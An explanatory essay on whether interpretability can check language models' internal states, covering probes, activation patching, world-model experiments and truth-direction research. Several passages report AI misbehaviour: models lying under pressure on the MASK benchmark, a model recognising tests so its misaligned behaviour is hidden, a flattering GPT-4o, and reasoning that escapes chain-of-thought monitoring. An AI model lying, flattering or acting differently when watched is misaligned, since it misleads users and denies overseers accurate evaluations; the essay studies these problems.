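# Can people verify that a machine's internal reasoning is true to the world, and can it be put into human reasons?

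## What there is to check: a machine's states, its words and the world

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one fragment at a time, computing each fragment with billions of additions and multiplications. Nobody wrote down the rules those calculations follow. Interpretability is the research field that tries to recover those rules by finding out what the numbers inside the model stand for and how they lead to the words it produces.

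Anyone checking such a program can compare its internal states (the numbers it computes along the way), the words it outputs, and the world those words describe. Often there is also an explanation, from the model itself or from a researcher, of how it reached its answer. People tend to treat all the possible comparisons as one question, whether to trust the model, so their answers are muddled.

### How text becomes numbers and numbers become text

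Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers from a table. In Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), each list has 4,096 numbers.

The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Gaperon. Each layer adds to the list at every position twice. An attention block fetches information from earlier positions, so that the list for "it" in "is it safe?" can pick up something from "bridge" a few words before. A feed-forward block then works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of small units, the neurons, and each neuron responds to some pattern in the list and adds a fixed contribution in proportion to its response. *A Geometric Perspective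 on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step as a plain sum:

*new list = old list + attention's contribution + feed-forward contribution*

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the list at the final position and multiplies it by another table, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

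An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one token (a piece of input), and an internal state is one or more activations. Gaperon has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers at each, which makes 131,072 numbers per token and about 2.6 million for a question of twenty tokens. These totals exclude the intermediate values inside each layer.

Programmers choose the number of layers and the length of the lists, but training sets the numbers in the tables. The program predicts the next token of some existing text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. It then shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. After enough repetitions, the tables hold whatever arrangement predicts text well. Later rounds of training adjust them further, for instance towards answers that people rate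 highly. In ordinary software, by contrast, a video-game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, quotes the researcher Chris Olah's description of these systems as "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares the developer to a gardener who picks the species and the trellis but cannot predict the shape of the plant.

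### Accuracy, honesty and faithfulness

An internal state is accurate if it matches the world. A model is honest if its output matches what it internally represents as true. An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation it is meant to explain.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) describes a triangle whose corners are a system's beliefs, its statements and the world. A system is "undeluded" if everything it believes is true, "honest" if it believes everything it states, and "truthful" if everything it states is true. An honest and undeluded system must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and all its beliefs are true. But a truthful system may be neither honest nor undeluded. A system that states and believes nothing meets all three definitions, which is why Evans and colleagues want developers to aim for usefulness too. The triangle does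 not cover faithfulness, which concerns how a system reaches its answer.

To distinguish these relations, suppose an engineer gives a model an inspection report and asks whether a footbridge can carry a ten-tonne truck. Suppose also that someone can read what the model internally represents as true, which is well beyond what present tools allow, and that a researcher has written an explanation of how the model reached its answer. In each of these four cases, the model answers "safe".

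| Case | The bridge | Internal state | Explanation | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but mistaken | unsafe | safe | correct | accuracy |
| Plain lie | unsafe | unsafe | correct | honesty |
| Lie that happens to be true | safe | unsafe | correct | accuracy and honesty |
| Right and honest, wrongly explained | safe | safe | wrong | faithfulness |

In the honest mistake, the model relies on a report written before the bridge cracked. In the plain lie, the model's instructions put pressure on it to keep a building project on schedule, and it answers to suit them. The lucky lie involves the same pressure and a misprint in the report. The misprint leads the model to take a sound bridge for a weak one, but it says the bridge is sound, which happens to be true. A test drive would confirm that answer. In the last case, the explanation cites the load limit in the report, but the model based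 its answer on the words "recently rebuilt" in the engineer's question. The answer is correct for this bridge, but the same computation could give a wrong answer for a recently rebuilt bridge with a low load limit.

In real models, greater accuracy does not always come with greater honesty. For *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 test items, each with a prompt that gives a model some reason to state a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement. They also asked about the same fact neutrally three times and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. They counted a pressured answer that contradicted this belief as a lie. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so models trained with more of it tended to be more accurate but, if anything, less honest. Ten widely used models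 lied on between 27% and 63% of the items. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the reason for measuring accuracy and honesty separately still holds. A more important limitation here is that the benchmark's measure of "belief" is another answer from the same model, given without the pressure, and the researchers did not examine the model's activations.

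A perfect honesty test would not be enough either. Evans and colleagues describe a failure they call strategic delusion. Suppose training rewards a model for answering "safe" when asked about bridges, and also penalises any mismatch between its answers and its beliefs. A model that believes every bridge is safe meets both conditions. A check on honesty therefore needs a check on accuracy beside it, or it may move the error from the model's answers into its beliefs, where it is harder to find.

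### Four basic tools

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from activations. To build one for the bridge, a researcher would collect activations from many sentences about sound structures and many about failing ones, then fit a boundary between the two groups. The most common kind, the linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results, and checks which side of a threshold the total falls on. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that a high score shows only that the activations carry information about the property, not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned the task itself from clues the network never combined, so researchers compare its score with its score on scrambled labels.

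An intervention changes an internal state on purpose to see whether the output changes as predicted. This gives evidence about whether the machine uses the information in that state, as well as whether the information is there. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the standard version, activation patching, with a model that is about to answer "Italy". The researcher runs the same model on a different input, saves what one component computes there, and pastes it into the original run, which changes the answer to "France". Later components sometimes compensate for a change, so a part that matters can seem to have no effect. Parts can also matter jointly, so changing one at a time can miss their effect, just as a room with two lamps stays lit when either one is switched off. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports that, for one idealised type of connection, patching one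 place at a time misses 30% of the dimensions of a standard class of possible interactions when two places are involved, and 71% when five are. In 171 of 185 runs on real models, the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible when the researchers changed both places together.

The sparse autoencoder, or learned dictionary of features, was a response to a disappointment. Single neurons seemed to respond to jumbles of unrelated things; one in an early image model fired for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, superposition, was that networks store more concepts than they have neurons and so must overlap them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries in a very large dictionary. Its training minimises

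*squared error of the rebuilt activation + α × total strength of the entries in use*

where α sets how strongly the training favours using few entries. People, or other models, then label each entry, known as a feature, by looking at the texts that switch it on. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, Amodei reports, and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts. When its researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations.

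Researchers now dispute whether the dictionary is needed at all. A Google DeepMind team that spent much of 2024 on the method had expected classifiers built on dictionary features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that they mostly did not. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description as the dictionaries do. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about 90% of neurons in one open model have a single main job, with positive and negative responses counted separately. That figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on the definition of "one job". In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic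 tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. The old pessimism about neurons therefore looks overdone, though a readable label on a neuron is still a hypothesis about what it does.

The easiest check is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. It is in plain language, and reading it requires no access to the model's activations. But the chain of thought is generated text like the rest of the model's output, and a model can do part of its reasoning without writing it down. That part appears to be growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without spelling out the reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning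 of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey sees this as a reason to monitor activations directly, including with newer methods that turn them into sentences.

### Scoring a detector

Much of the evidence on these tools comes as one of two scores. Suppose a lie detector rates six answers, with higher numbers meaning more suspicious. It gives the two lies 0.9 and 0.4, and the four honest answers 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

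AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector ranks a random lie above a random honest answer. Two lies and four honest answers make eight pairs. The lie at 0.9 outranks all four honest answers and the lie at 0.4 outranks three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Using the detector requires choosing a threshold. If it flags scores of 0.5 and above, it catches one of the two lies (50%) and clears three of the four honest answers (75%). Balanced accuracy is the average of those rates, 62.5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches both lies and still clears three honest answers, which raises balanced accuracy to 87.5% without changing the AUROC. The two rates are averaged because lies may be rare. If 2 answers in 100 are lies, a detector that never flags anything is right 98% of the time, but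 its balanced accuracy is 50%.

You can't tell from either score what share of alarms will be false. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, a detector that catches every lie and flags 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 99.5%, but about ten of every eleven alarms are false.

### Checking the result and checking the process

An engineer who doubts a model's answer that a bridge is safe can recalculate the load or test the bridge with weights. This verifies the result for that bridge without examining the inside of the model. Verifying the process means establishing which facts the computation drew on and whether the answer would have changed if those facts had been different. A sound process can still produce a false answer, since the report the model used may be out of date, but it gives people some basis for judging answers that nobody has tested.

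Checking the reasoning process matters most when people cannot check the result. Some results come too late, such as whether a bridge lasts eighty years. Others are too difficult for the checker to judge. Evans and colleagues imagine a hunter-gatherer who has to assess the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs, and suggest that people may end up in a similar position with very capable systems.

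Results can also mislead when the system can tell a test from real use. Nanda and colleagues report that when Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%, so intervening on the process corrected a measurement of the result.

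However, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) points to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which at one stage flattered its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes by ordinary analysis and fixed them through training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, studying the model's activations did not contribute. Potts advocates interpretability but, if responsible for a model's safety today, would still put behavioural testing first, while investing in the study of internals for when such testing starts to fail.

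### Access and understanding

Optimists about checking a network's internal process start from an advantage that brain researchers have never had. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) notes that researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. Potts adds that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. They ought to be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still trying to understand.

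Sceptics accept all of this and deny that it amounts to understanding. Anyone can follow the simple arithmetic each neuron does, but *Towards Monosemanticity* also concedes that this does not explain why the arithmetic produces the behaviour. Someone can know the rules a system runs on and have a complete record of it, yet still have no useful account of what it is doing. Amodei himself gives economies and snowflakes as comparisons. Nanda, a founder of the field, has moved towards the sceptics' view. Wiblin, introducing an interview, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. Nanda and colleagues call near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach, though they do not rule it out. The best recent evidence on the other side is Cammarata's findings about neurons,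 which are a year newer.

The two camps disagree less than it sounds, because they mostly have different tasks in mind. Access makes particular claims testable. For example, if someone proposes that the model relied on the load limit, a researcher can alter the trace of the load limit in the activations and see whether the answer changes. But someone still has to propose the claim, and human vocabulary may not have a word for what the network responds to. One well-chosen intervention may be enough to find a bad reason, but showing that there is none would require an account of every route by which the answer could have arisen. *Position* (2026), an audit of published interpretability work, found that even a celebrated study of a single small skill in the small model GPT-2 did not state whether its account was complete in that sense.

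## When an internal state represents the world, and when it gets the world wrong

The footbridge cases assumed that something inside the model stood for "safe" or "unsafe". This is trivially true in machine learning, where researchers call almost any activation between input and output a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science reserve the word for a state that stands in for some feature of the world and helps explain what the system does. Only such a state can be accurate or inaccurate.

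Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers widely accept and turns each into an experiment on a language model. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information in its task, and if an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition. A belief, as a special kind of representation, would have to meet further conditions such as coherence, according to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024).

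### Information, use and error

Smoke carries information about fire, because anyone who sees smoke is less unsure whether something is burning. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) places probes in this tradition. The amount of information is a difference:

*information = uncertainty about the property − uncertainty left after reading the activation*

Suppose half the bridges in a test set are safe, so there is one bit of uncertainty about each bridge. A probe's average loss, a penalty for putting too little probability on the right answer, cannot fall below the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. If a probe has an average loss of 0.2 bits on new examples, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about safety.

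A successful probe therefore shows that an internal state carries information about something but, as Ferrando and colleagues warn, not that the model uses that information. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the city's streets and the type of ink available at the factory that printed it, although a driver uses only the information about the streets.

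Harding proposes testing whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it from an activation and leaving everything else there unchanged. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it uses a state that represents whether the subject is singular or plural, removing that information should make the two words about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" and "were" instead, the experimenter has damaged something else. Nobody can check every other property the activation carries, so Harding treats removing only the target information as an ideal that real experiments approach.

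To test whether an internal state is wrong, researchers shift it towards the correct value and check whether the model's output improves. Suppose a model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher shifts the relevant state towards "noun". If the model now accepts the sentence, the state was wrong and the error affected the model's judgement. A state with no information about nouns and verbs could not have been wrong about them, because it would not have represented them at all.

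An internal state can be wrong only if there is a standard of correctness for it. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, information cannot provide that standard, because a state carries the information that a bridge is safe only if the bridge is safe. Harding draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who bases the standard on the task that learning or selection has shaped the system to perform. A state is then incorrect if it leads the rest of the system to treat the input as having a property that the input lacks.

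Yetman rejects the third condition because a map's correctness alone doesn't explain whether a driver arrives. A driver who follows a good map in the normal way arrives, but one who reliably misreads the same map reliably gets lost. This is a good reason to be careful about inferring accuracy from success, but a weaker reason to drop the condition. The condition requires only that a state can be wrong, since otherwise there would be nothing to check it against.

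### A board inside a network

The classic experiment uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. So whether a move is legal can depend on discs several squares away.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with no mention of a board, colours or rules. After training, the network's top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the games that begin with one of the opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. Tested on the full range of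 games, this copy chose illegal moves 0.02% of the time.

A probe then predicted the contents of each square from the activations with an error rate of 1.7%. Answering "empty" every time gives an error rate of 47%, and a probe on an untrained network with random weights reduced this to about 26%. The untrained network's activations still carried some information about the board because the moves it was given affected them.

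The stronger evidence came from interventions. Li and colleagues picked a square, altered the network's activations until the probe read the other colour there, and let the network finish computing its predicted moves. They counted an error for each legal move on the altered board that the network missed and each illegal move it included. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 across 1,000 positions. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, and for which the network cannot have memorised responses, they reduced it from 2.59 to 0.06. The edits also meet the third condition, since they made the network predict moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one.

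Li and colleagues had needed a nonlinear probe, because linear probes for black, white and empty never got their error rate below 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network codes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. With those labels, a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time. Adding a single direction to the activations was enough to flip a disc, and it reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. So a probe may fail only because the researcher tested for the wrong concept.

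The board explains only part of the network's play. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network increasingly often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler shortcuts become good enough once few squares are empty. Editing the board late in the game still changed the moves as expected, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to have more than one way to work out the legal moves.

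Othello is also an easy case because the list of moves completely determines the board, so researchers can calculate what every square should hold. They could not work out a bridge's condition that way from an inspection report. The experiment shows that learning to continue sequences can produce a representation of the situation behind them, but it does not show how often large language models form such representations of things outside the text.

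### Manhattan by taxi

The best-known contrary evidence comes from a similar experiment with a messier world: Manhattan, with its 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built routes from records of taxi rides, wrote each as a list of turns, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The predicted turn was possible nearly 100% of the time, and the models usually found the shortest route. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' output included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist, and the models' navigation broke down when they were forced to take detours. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the real map.

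In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas published a reply, *World Modeling in Transformers*, which studied the internal activations of the model trained on random walks through the city. They could read 99.6% of intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn then went straight to the destination in at least one ride. They recovered the streets less completely. Given an intersection and a turn, a probe found the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time.

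Beckmann and colleagues argue that the fault lay in how the model tracked its position on the map, rather than in the map itself. The model stores the intersections in superposition, so their codes overlap. On unusually long rides, the signal for the true position weakens, and another intersection's signal can become stronger. Test rides began a median of 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in training, and the model made an impossible turn on 8.5% of them. When the researchers cleared the competing signals, the probability of impossible turns fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. This is close to Harding's test for error, in which correcting a state improves the output.

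Beckmann and colleagues also re-examined one of the original tests. If two routes end at the same corner, a model that recognises the corner should allow the same continuations after both. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the activations held the correct shared corner, including the 94 that failed the test.

For the random-walk model, this evidence is better than a map reconstructed from behaviour because it comes from interventions on the model's internal states. But the model is still not a good navigator. Forced detours led to an impossible turn on about a quarter of rides, so Vafa and colleagues were right that you can tell little from near-perfect directions about how the model handles a blocked road. Beckmann and colleagues also had the true map to guide their search, so they knew which intersections to look for. Nobody has a list like that for most of what a language model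 might represent.

### Orbits without gravity

A year after the taxi study, some of the same researchers turned to planets. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force, proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them:

*F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²*

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in them (R² above 0.9999). They reasoned that a model with Newton's law inside it should be able to work out forces from a few examples. They trained it further on a small sample of true forces, had it predict others, and used a program that searches for formulas to describe its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different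 formulas, all wrong. One was *F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))*, which leaves out distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a simple predictor that worked directly from the true masses, positions and velocities.

The researchers also tested three commercial language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving them ten true force values for each of five solar systems. Most of the models' predictions were also poor. But the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three, so this small test is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

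In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the original transformer received its data. The 2025 study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so at the start of training neighbouring positions were represented no more similarly than distant ones. Even after training, the best linear prediction of position from those tokens had an R² of only 0.86. Without reliable distances, a model cannot calculate a force that depends on them.

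Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with a little noise added during training, and varied how many past positions the model could use. When it could use the last 100, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the forces with about 0.9. When it could use only the last two, the probes scored about 0.999 for the forces and 0.9 for the ellipse. The 100-position model, which represented Kepler's ellipse more accurately than Newton's forces, made better predictions than the two-position model.

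That model is not wrong about the planets, which do move in ellipses. It lacks a precise state for force, which is different from having a false one. The strange formulas in the 2025 study can be read similarly. They describe the model's output after extra training on forces, so they are better evidence that it lacked Newton's law than that it had been calculating orbits with a strange alternative. Liu and colleagues' evidence is also limited. It comes from probes, which test only Harding's first condition, and their simulated sun always had the same mass, which made the task easier than the original.

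### From good performance to an accurate picture

These experiments bear on a common argument, that a system which performs so well must picture the world correctly. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. The system performs well over a wide range of cases.
2. It could do so only if its internal states represented the relevant part of the world.
3. States that guide a system to success must be accurate.

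The first premise is harder to establish than it looks, as the superhuman Go program KataGo shows. In Go, players try to surround each other's stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that is poor at ordinary Go but beats KataGo by capturing a large ring of its stones. Humans can easily play these positions correctly, yet millions of ordinary games had not revealed KataGo's weakness. The attack worked even when KataGo searched with up to ten million visits per move, and one of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned to win the same way without a computer's help. Retraining KataGo on such positions helped only partly. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new ring attack won 65% of games against a retrained version, and that after another round of defence a further attack still won 56%, with KataGo using 65,536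 visits per move.

We can't tell from the defeats what went wrong inside KataGo. It may have an internal state that wrongly represents the ring as safe, or it may have a correct one that a later step misuses. Given the taxi case, it would be rash to assume the first explanation without testing it through an intervention.

The plausibility of the second premise depends on how hard the task is. Vafa and colleagues, in the taxi study, imagine a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with room is a legal choice. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal choice in more than 99% of positions, even though it represents nothing. Othello is much more demanding. Yetman argues that a table of memorised answers could not have handled the missing quarter of the games, and cites a similar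 result for a language model. Researchers gave the model 60 pairs of colour codes and names, then asked about colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. The figure was 36% when they rearranged the pairs in a way that kept the relations between colours, and 13% when they scrambled the pairs at random. The premise is plausible for tests like these, where memory and luck are poor explanations, but a claim about any particular internal state still needs an intervention to support it.

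The third premise is the weakest. Yetman describes a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and gets everything else wrong. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map. Similarly, when Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained Othello models further to output the whole board, the boards often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the right next moves. The models had kept more of the board than they needed to continue the game, since a transformer trained on Othello moves could learn to tell which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

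The taxi model can make legal turns while its internal state represents the wrong intersection, so someone watching only the turns would miss the error. Intersections that offer the same legal turns tend to have similar codes, and when the model confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still possible. Its record of recent positions then helps it recover.

A model's correct answers are therefore evidence of its accuracy only about differences that would have changed the answer in the cases tested. If a model correctly judges whether each of a thousand bridges is safe, but the answer never depended on a hidden crack, its record is not evidence of whether it can represent one.

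## Whether a model has beliefs that can be read as true or false

To check a model's honesty, people must compare its statements with what it believes, but a model may represent things it doesn't believe. A novelist can imagine a bridge collapsing without believing that it collapsed. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that finding which concepts are active in a model is not enough to show what it believes. If "bridge" and "collapse" are both active, the model may be representing that the bridge will collapse or that it won't. Even when people can identify the whole proposition, the model may believe it, aim to make it true, or suppose it for the sake of argument.

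A system can store a proposition without believing it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, discuss the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's example of Wikipedia, which contains the information that Burundi is south of Rwanda but "knows" it only as a figure of speech. Wikipedia only stores the sentence, whereas a believer's other thoughts and actions depend on the belief.

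### Four criteria

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein look for something in a model's activations that separates the claims the model treats as true from those it treats as false, and that helps determine what the model writes. A probe might find a candidate, such as a direction in the activations. The better the candidate meets four criteria, the more it is like a belief.

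| Criterion | A case that passes | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | "Tripoli is a city in Libya" reads as true and "Rome is the name of a country" as false | Both read as true |
| Coherence: the readings fit together logically and survive rewording | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" get the same reading | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both read as true |
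| Uniformity: one way of reading works across subjects | A direction found with sentences about cities also sorts sentences about plants | For plants, the same direction is reversed |
| Use: the model relies on the state as one relies on a belief | Pushing "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false makes the model recommend a newspaper in the rain | The same push leaves its advice unchanged |

Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well, but researchers can test it only on settled questions. They can test coherence on unsettled ones too. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but "even" and "odd" should still get opposite readings. Uniformity mainly helps people read the model's beliefs. A model could track truth differently for every subject, but then nobody could use a method developed on easy questions to read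 its beliefs about hard ones.

It matters whether the model uses the information a probe finds, for the same reason as in Harding's conditions. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who makes excellent share forecasts by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. Those forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions.

### Searching for truth without labels

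An influential early method relied on coherence alone. Contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, needs no list of correct answers, so it seemed to offer a way to read a model's knowledge on questions that people cannot answer. It has four steps:

1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
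2. Run both texts through the model and save an activation from each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply recognise the last word.
4. Fit a probe that turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. Choose the probe's weights to minimise the average loss over all the questions.

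The loss for one question is

*(p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + min(p(yes), p(no))²*

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises the uninformative solution of giving 0.5 to everything. Suppose the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the second is 0.2² = 0.04, and the loss is 0.05. Giving 0.5 to both would produce a loss of 0.25, and giving 1 and 0 would produce a loss of zero. The method averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no) to get its final answer. Here the average is 0.85, so the answer is "yes".

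The probe's output does not measure the model's confidence. Changing a pair of outputs from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 reduces the loss from 0.16 to 0.0001, however unsure the model is. The loss also does not determine which end of the scale means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%.

The probes were right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The method seemed to have found knowledge in the model even when the model's answers were wrong.

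Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot distinguish knowledge from other features. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, a probe can set p(yes) = *h* and p(no) = 1 − *h*, where *h* is 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The first term of the loss is then (*h* − *h*)² = 0, and the second is also 0 because either *h* or 1 − *h* is always 0. In this example, the probe achieves the lowest possible loss while detecting only whether the question contains the letter k.

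Checking more of the laws of probability would not solve the problem, because many properties other than truth also satisfy those laws. For example, Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1.

The proof shows that bad probes exist but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" instead. In another version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion rather than the tone of the review, though they may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the final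 word of the prompt. A probe trained on labelled answers did well throughout, so the activations contained the right information, but coherence was not enough to pick it out.

### Whether there is one truth direction

Researchers can look for truth directly when they have statements labeled true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the larger models, the activations for true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. Probes trained on number comparisons classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95% accuracy.

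Marks and Tegmark also tested whether changing the model's activations changes its verdicts. They used true and false sentences about cities to find a direction in the 13-billion-parameter model's activations, added it to the activations for false statements about Spanish words, and asked the model to label those statements true or false. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, the shift scored 0.77. The opposite shift, applied to true statements, scored 0.90. This is good evidence that something shared between the city and Spanish statements affects the model's verdicts. But a direction found from likely and unlikely text, with no true or false statements, scored 0.70 and 0.54, so the experiment does not show that the shared thing is truth.

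Negation causes more trouble for truth probes. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an earlier kind of probe that had done well on unfamiliar subjects. Reading the last layer of a LLaMA model, it was right about 82.6% of scientific facts, but only 40.8% of negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Training it on the original facts and another set of negated sentences raised the second figure to just 52.6%. The initial score below 50% suggests that the probe had learned something that often gives the wrong answer when a sentence contains "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be close association, since "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether a sentence asserts or denies the link.

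Later work has made this explanation more convincing. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of a 32-layer Llama model. From the fourth layer on, probes trained on plain statements about cities were nearly perfect on such statements. But between layers 4 and 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0, and only by the middle layers did they rank them correctly. The model seems to compute the association first and account for "not" afterwards, so researchers who each study a single layer can reach opposite conclusions.

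The model matters as well as the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that a probe's success with negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe. In *Represented but misread* (2026), a direction found from plain statements ranked true negated statements below false ones in two models that had only learned to predict text. The gap was 1.28 standard deviations in one model and 1.43 in the other. After further training on example answers, true negated statements ranked above false ones, by 0.69 and 3.05 standard deviations respectively.

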